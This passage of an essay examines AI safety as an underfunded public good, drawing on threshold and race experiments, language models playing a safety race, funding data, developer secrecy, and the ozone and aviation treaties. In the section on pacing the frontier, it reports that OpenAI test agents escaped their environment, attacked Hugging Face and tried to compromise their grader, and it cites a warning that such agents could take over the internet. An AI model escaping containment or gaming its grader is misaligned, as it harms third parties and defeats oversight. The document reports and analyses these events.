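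A player who pays a fair share of the target, €20, keeps €20 if the group reaches it. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. So reaching the target makes the group clearly richer only in the 90% version. Even then, only about half of the groups reached it, according to the summary in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, and most groups in the whole experiment failed.

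The failures at 90% are failures of cooperation, but those at 10% aren't, at least in terms of the players' own money, because success would have cost them more than it saved. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses to pay for safety may be free-riding, or it may just think the risk is small, in which case the remedy is better evidence about the risk.

Players in that game knew the target. Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012 that cooperation collapses when players don't know it. Their later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty it takes to cause that collapse. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the rules. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid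 €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15.

Suppose a group is on course to buy exactly 150 chips. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, a player who buys one fewer €1 chip loses €15, so nobody wants to. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so buying the chip loses them €0.80 overall. The ten players together would gain €2 from the chip, but nobody buys it, for the same reason that five developers wouldn't pay for the safety study. Without any €1 chips, the group can't get past 100 chips.

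The same calculation for each version predicts the results quite well. There were ten groups in each:

| Threshold | What another €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | About €15, if the group would otherwise just miss | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

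Groups had some success only where the chip was worth more than the €1 it cost. The 40% figure somewhat understates how well groups did in the second version. Averaged over all possible thresholds, they had a 75% chance of avoiding the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed only once, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people, in groups of six, play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, starting with $40 each. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of the money they had left. Uncertainty still lowered a group's chance of avoiding this loss, from 90% when players knew the threshold was $120 to 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Even so, players contributed $101 per group, although the game-theoretic prediction for self-interested players was about $11.

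Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't help, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of success to 61%. With ten groups per version, this could be luck. Oddly, only two of the ten groups given the narrower range bought complete safety, which took $22 per player instead of the $20 that most were aiming for.

AI developers are in a worse position than any of these players, because nobody can say, even within a reliable range, how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. Red lines like those the Venice scientists proposed would give developers a definite number to stay below. But the danger wouldn't start at that number, so governments would have to penalize developers for crossing it.

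Communication helps to some extent. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three players contribute nothing for the first three rounds, while three others contributed the maximum. This left the first three richer, and they went on contributing less. When players could make non-binding pledges, the richer ones offered to make up for their lower contributions, and groups succeeded much more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results but had no effect on committed free-riders.

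### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that, unlike the games above, gives a prize for beating the other player. Pairs of players act as companies in a technology race. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more immediately: 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize.

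The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability is

maximum risk × share of the company's choices that were Unsafe

With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that played Unsafe a third of the time has a 20% chance of a setback. Tied players each face this risk, and losers don't.

Because a tiny lead is enough to win, Unsafe is tempting even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, choosing Unsafe once wins the race but carries a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Playing Safe in every round gives a tie and 59 points. This resembles the case in Polborn's model in which a small advantage decides the contest and all restraint disappears.

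If both players think this way and keep matching each other, they can end up much worse off, but only if the maximum risk is high:

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | If both always play Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the 10% version, racing isn't a mistake even for the pair as a whole. Only the other two versions are dilemmas, and in those players still chose Unsafe more than half of the time.

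Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 340 finished. Participants earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes. The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who took bigger gambles in a separate task didn't play Unsafe more often. Players chose Unsafe more often in a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%.

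The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, with odds more than twice as high in one version of the analysis. The effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the analysis they had registered, which allows for the possibility that some pairs may be more reckless than others.

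The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this effect was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though this is a reasonable hypothesis for the next experiment to test.

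In this game, a setback also wipes out only the winner's earnings, so there is no public harm and nobody free-rides on anyone else's caution. In the terms of Gan's model, the experiment includes the contest but not the hazard externality. Testing both would require a setback at either company to wipe out both players' earnings. The threshold games don't test both either, because they have a shared loss but no prize for coming first.

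### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play this race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
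| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but averages don't show how differently the players behaved. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 typical patterns of play. Humans showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to the prediction of an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy successful strategies. In that model, Unsafe choices fall from 99% at a maximum risk of 10% to 2% at 90%. Humans hardly changed their behaviour by comparison.

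When Pham and colleagues changed the instructions to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The percentages in the table therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and are weak evidence of how safely a company that uses the model would behave.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't in the table. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may well do better.

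They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players.

### From players to companies and states

Experiments like these are best at showing how a change of rules affects behavior. Fehr and Gächter's students contributed about six times as much on average in the last round with punishment as the same students did in the last round without it, whether their groups stayed fixed or changed. So it is probably a mistake to explain a company's free-riding by the character of the people who run it.

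These experiments don't show how large the effects would be in real companies. Nobody can convert a 56% rate of Unsafe choices in a race for £2 into the probability that a company skips a safety test when billions of dollars are at stake. Players could lose only money that the experimenters had given them, and they didn't risk being killed, sued or fired.

Punishment may also work differently outside the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter found that free-riding made contributors angry, and they think anger is why people pay to punish. A company's board may be less willing to spend shareholders' money on revenge. An AI developer also cannot take away a tenth of a rival's earnings for a small fee, but a government can fine a company or restrict trade with another country.

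States act through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had players elect someone to play a threshold game for them. The players favoured representatives who pushed other groups into cooperating on unequal terms. Experiments in which students play for themselves may therefore be poor predictors of how negotiators behave.

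It's hard to say whether real developers would be more or less careful than the players in the AI race. The players could see every choice their rival had made, which should make it easier for both to hold back, whereas companies can hide their research. But the players were also anonymous strangers who couldn't talk to each other or sign an agreement, and companies and governments can do both.

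## What safety research has been funded, shared and withheld

Donors now give more than a billion dollars a year to AI safety research, so the simplest version of the public-goods theory, which predicts that almost nobody will pay for it, is clearly wrong. A more careful version predicts that there will be some funding but too little, and that developers will share the findings they lose least by giving away. The record fits this version better, though it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is.

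### How much funders give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 funders give to AI safety work. (Manifund runs a grant platform and is one of the 13.) These were its best guesses at the start of November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
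| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1,850 million |

Some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, still hadn't published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. Despite these uncertainties, funding has clearly grown. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and about the same amount again in August 2026 alone. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher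 Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

Public grant programmes are smaller. Two US research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly offer universities about $1.5 million per award for work on interpretability, control and robustness. The UK's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. Companies also give in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

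The 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving. That is one person for every $13 million of expected giving, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint.

### Safety's share of research papers

Safety also makes up a growing share of published AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences by its title and abstract, and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a separate count, found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with most of the growth after 2023. An older Georgetown University count, reported in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), found about 2% for 2017 to 2022 but is now well out of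 date.

These counts probably overstate the amount of safety research a little, since some papers on safety mostly measure capability (the safetywashing problem). Research on harms to a particular group can also stay scarce while the total grows quickly. At the four machine-learning venues in *Whose Safety?*, only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety or ethics focused on race.

### Why a small share proves little

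Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The expected donations to AI safety come to $1 for every $400 of that. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of the $740 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, and the donations exclude whatever developers spend on their own safety teams.

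Even a perfect comparison of spending wouldn't show that safety research is undersupplied. Under Samuelson's test, it is undersupplied if the next study would be worth more to everyone combined than it costs. Safety's share of spending doesn't measure this, and it may be small because data centres need expensive chips and power, whereas a safety study may need only a few people and some computer time.

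The donations amount to less than 0.01% of US GDP, far below the average best amount to spend in Jones's simulations. But in many of those simulations the best amount was zero, so someone who is sure that the shortfall is enormous has to be fairly sure that the research works.

The projects that funders turn away are better evidence. In a $1 million round that a new programme called grantmaking.ai completed in July 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and the money covered 33. At least 58 projects that reviewers thought worthwhile therefore got nothing from that round. Larger funders describe a different shortage. Coefficient Giving still rejects some good proposals, but it also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. Money relieves a shortage of that kind slowly,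 because experienced researchers take years to train. (A funder of safety research would probably think the field needs more of it in any case, so this evidence isn't neutral.)

More than half of the expected 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn are also funding the whole $63 million main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Organisations with several funders often get money from these same sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's main supporters.

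This resembles Olson's privileged group, except that these donors don't expect personal benefits worth what they give. The supply therefore depends on a few people's fortunes and opinions, and it could grow suddenly. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets and models how much of it might reach AI safety and how much the field could use well.

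### Who pays for shared work and who can use it

| What | Who pays | Who benefits | Who can be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' papers and free tools | The developer | Other developers, researchers and the public | Nobody after publication, but the developer chooses what to publish |
| Tests of a rival's model | The company that does the testing | The rival, its customers and the public | Everyone, if the rival refuses access or the tester keeps the results |
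| Frontier Model Forum's research fund | AI companies and philanthropists | Grantees and anyone who reads their work | Nobody after publication |
| Government AI institutes | Taxpayers | Governments, developers and the public | The public, from confidential results |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government | Every government and reader | Nobody |
| Alignment Project | The UK government, companies and charities | Grantees and anyone who uses their findings | Nobody after publication |
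| METR's assessments | Donors, while developers provide access | Developers, governments and the public | The public, from whatever the developer removes |

Developers give away some testing tools as well as research. Anthropic's Petri, for example, lets anyone use one model to probe another for bad behaviour. It is harder to tell whether companies publish less than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers at five AI conferences with an industry author has fallen since a peak in 2018–2021. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that the number of preprints by industry researchers alone rose by about 36% in 2025. Both can be true because total AI preprints grew by almost the same percentage, while papers co-written by companies and universities grew by only 16%. Both studies cover AI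 research in general, so they can't show whether companies are holding back safety findings.

Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 for problems their own tests might have missed, such as made-up facts and misalignment. OpenAI tested two Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

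A swap like this avoids free-riding because each company tests the other's models in return for having its own tested. But these models were already public, and inspecting a rival's models before release is more sensitive because the inspectors may learn what their competitor is about to sell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between frontier developers, aimed at dangers that arise before release, such as leaks. The size of the prize suggests that the fund doesn't expect companies to start these inspections on their own.

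Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund is the nearest real equivalent to the five developers in the earlier example agreeing to split the cost of a study. The fund started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, part of it from philanthropists. It gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grantees in 2026, and appears to be winding down. By comparison, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution.

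We would expect a small joint fund if the companies were free-riding on each other, but the fund's small size doesn't prove that they are. Each company also pays for its own safety research and may prefer work it can direct. The Forum also arranges for its members to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This information is a club good, since outsiders don't see it.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models with public money. The UK institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of such institutes that started in 2024 under another name. Shared test methods are a coordination good, because results are easier to compare when every institute measures the same thing. Finlay (2026)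 argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* for linking the network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure. Access to unreleased models is harder to share than test methods, because developers have reason to give it only to testers who keep secrets. This leaves out most of the world's governments.

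The **International AI Safety Report** comes closest to a pure public good of everything in the table. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is free to read, and its secretariat is at the UK institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. One government's money therefore provides a summary of the evidence for everyone, as with a best-shot good.

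But the report's experts can review only the evidence that reaches them. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, complain that most AI research and development happens behind closed doors. They also call for a trust fund to help poorer countries take part in the UN's discussions.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have joined the UK institute and several charities in paying for the Alignment Project, a research fund. A pool like this could reduce free-riding if each contributor saw the others pay. But nobody has published how much each one contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is paying its share or giving just enough to be listed as a backer.

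**METR.** Donors fund METR's work, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, so they can't buy a favourable one. The companies do give METR access and free use of their models, though, and they can limit what it sees and publishes.

### What developers withhold

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, with a few exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

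From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it data on computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

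The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove confidential information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one missing part was the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR also said the redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

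Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

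This is an extreme case of safety-capability entanglement. Knowing what speeds up AI research helps the public judge how fast the danger is growing, but it also helps competitors catch up. Anthropic could have removed the same pages whether it cared only about its lead or only about preventing catastrophe, so we can infer little about its motives from the redactions. The public can read METR's conclusion but must trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence. A second evaluator or a regulator could check the full evidence without publishing it. Anthropic has promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and they might do some of this.

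Secrecy is easier to justify in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did publish a warning and advice to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and doesn't have the same weaknesses.

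An organisation can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works, so the secrecy does defenders little harm. Publishing the attack would help criminals and spies immediately, whereas replacing encryption takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 because of the new information. By contrast, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check METR's estimate without the redacted evidence.

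The companies and the government may disagree on how far the caution should go. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In a joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

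Anthropic has published other findings of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two decisions fit a long-standing practice among security researchers, who publish a flaw freely if it puts nobody at risk and otherwise wait until people have had time to protect themselves.

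### Sharing nuclear locks with rivals

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war, so each nuclear power is safer if its rivals' weapons have good locks and safety devices. But explaining how to secure a warhead can reveal how the warhead works. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has sometimes helped its rivals with this technology and sometimes refused.

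The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. At the end of that year John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the locks and build its own. The speech gave away very little, because Soviet engineers who knew that such a lock was possible could design one without American blueprints.

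Help with more advanced safety systems came only after the Cold War, and it went to Russia. In 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other, and their scientists then worked together for years. In 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

When China sought help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the technology would teach China too much about American weapons. Scientists from the two countries' laboratories began meeting in the mid-1990s, but the meetings stopped a few years later amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

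After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered sharing locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan, an uneasy partner rather than a rival. They spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, training and other security measures, but did not share the locks. One obstacle was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping any country other than the five nuclear powers it recognises to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

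Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by working together and can't easily write down. To pass it on, scientists on both sides need enough contact and trust to work out what they can discuss without revealing secrets. American and Russian scientists built such a relationship, while American and Chinese scientists had only begun to.

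Politics also explains some of the same facts. Relations with Russia were unusually warm in the early 1990s, and Russia already knew how to build advanced warheads, so the United States had less to lose by helping it than by helping China. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart, and good relations between governments probably made the scientists' contacts possible.

If Ding is right, AI companies and governments should find it easiest to share safety measures that work as soon as someone describes them, such as a warning that a certain trick gets past safeguards. Sharing methods that depend on experience with frontier models will require people to work together for several years. Routine joint testing may therefore be worth more than its immediate results, because it lets researchers at rival companies and institutes build trust before they need it. As the Pakistani worry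 suggests, a country may also refuse a rival's safety software, however good it is, if it can't check the software for hidden controls.

### Why developers supply safety voluntarily

Competing companies may pay for safety to build a good reputation, meet customer demand, attract recruits or keep regulation away, or because they are worried about the risk. A company can have all of these motives at once, but they predict different behaviour.

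Companies that care about their reputation should do safety work that outsiders notice. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, needed to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models weren't too dangerous. OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would at first get access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model. Reputation less obviously explains why Anthropic reported that a rival's model was better aligned than its own, or let METR reveal, just before the share sale, that its August report had understated the acceleration. But such disclosures can earn a company a name for honesty, and a company about to sell shares may face lawsuits if it hides bad news.

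Customer demand explains why companies protect their customers, as in Tsoy's example of the travel agencies, but it explains little of the protection that bystanders get. For example, AI companies that move their systems to stronger encryption protect their customers' data, so they would have a reason to do it even if they didn't care about anyone else.

Many researchers want to publish, so a company that lets them can hire better people. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the papers still coming from industry may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds, which is consistent with companies allowing publication to attract researchers. If recruitment is their main reason, companies will withhold a finding when keeping it secret is worth more to them than the researcher's goodwill.

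Companies also have reason to look responsible while the Trump administration encourages them to police themselves on safety. A similar concern for appearances may have influenced the founders of the Frontier Model Forum when they created its fund. They announced it a week before the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, and it has since dwindled. But this is only one case, and the fund may have shrunk for other reasons.

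Worry about the risk is the hardest motive to test, because it should lead companies to take costly precautions that outsiders never see. It probably plays a part. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI took the risks too lightly. But worry can also give a company a reason to keep findings secret, as McCandlish's statement shows, so we can't measure a company's concern by how much it publishes.

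The first four motives encourage safety work that investors, customers, job applicants or officials notice. Unnoticed protection for bystanders depends mostly on the fifth, and it is where public money and rules can add most. Developers also differ in how worried they are, which matters most for weakest-link goods such as protection against misuse.

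## Attempts to agree on common safety rules and a slower pace

A developer that worries about falling behind may accept a costly safety measure if its competitors have to accept it too. Countries have agreed on common rules before. The treaty that protects the ozone layer and the rules for international flights both worked largely because countries that stayed out lost something they wanted.

### How the ozone treaty and aviation rules deal with outsiders

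CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A country that kept making them would still have benefited from everyone else's cuts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed to halve their use of CFCs within about ten years, and later agreed to stop altogether. They also agreed to ban trade in CFCs with non-members, and later in products containing them, so a country that stayed out could lose both suppliers and customers. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, which reassured the first to sign that they wouldn't be acting alone.

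Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from the early 1990s, money from a common fund to cover the cost of switching. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on because the United States had so much to gain. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. The United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion if it had cut its CFCs alone, which made the world what Olson called a privileged group. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the costs and benefits of slowing AI.

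Air measurements also reveal cheating on the ozone treaty. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries set minimum aviation safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots that meet them. The agency can't ground anyone's planes, but its members can close their airports to them. Since 1992, American officials have checked whether other countries' aviation regulators meet the international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can't add flights to the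 United States. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023.

AI resembles these cases in some ways. Only a few companies build frontier models, they buy their most advanced chips from even fewer suppliers, and they want customers abroad. But the differences are large:

| | Ozone | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders lose | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Routes and passengers | Little so far |
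| How others can detect cheating | Trade records and measurements of the air | Inspections, and aircraft that land at foreign airports | Mostly through what companies disclose, plus signs such as chip purchases and power use |
| Cost of complying | Fairly low once substitutes were available | Modest compared with the value of flying abroad | Possibly the lead in a race |
| Harm that one outsider can do | Small if it produces little | Mostly to its own passengers | Possibly global |

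Verification is the hardest of these problems. Satellites can photograph a data centre and utilities can measure its electricity use, but neither method shows whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more powerful model. There is also no agreed unit for measuring AI capability, whereas CFCs are measured in tonnes. Checking compliance with a limit on the pace of development therefore requires inspectors or monitoring devices inside the companies, and the companies have to let them in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement that would otherwise last can collapse if rivals take a long time to notice cheating.

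### Promises at three AI summits

Governments and companies first tried voluntary promises. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Governments there also backed the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, which is still published. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. The large American developers did publish frameworks, several of them only days before the deadline, but each chose its own limits. More than two dozen governments also agreed in Seoul to work on shared danger thresholds in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but that summit produced none, and the United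 States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The promises that lasted were easy to keep or left each company free to interpret them for itself.

Appeals for a pause also failed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called on all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer stopped, because none could be confident that the others would.

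### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on the next Astra model. This shows that a developer will sometimes slow down on its own after an embarrassing accident, at least for a while.

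On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly lower the risk.

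The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
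- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify them.

Holland & Knight describe how the middle step could work. If a model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, for example, its developer has to pass specified safety tests before going further. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Such a checkpoint is more flexible than a fixed speed limit because developers can move faster if safety research does. It resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

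The embedded evaluators matter most for the economics, since the other steps need someone to detect cheating. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they can detect it without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside may also want a job at the company. Karpf thinks the result could resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

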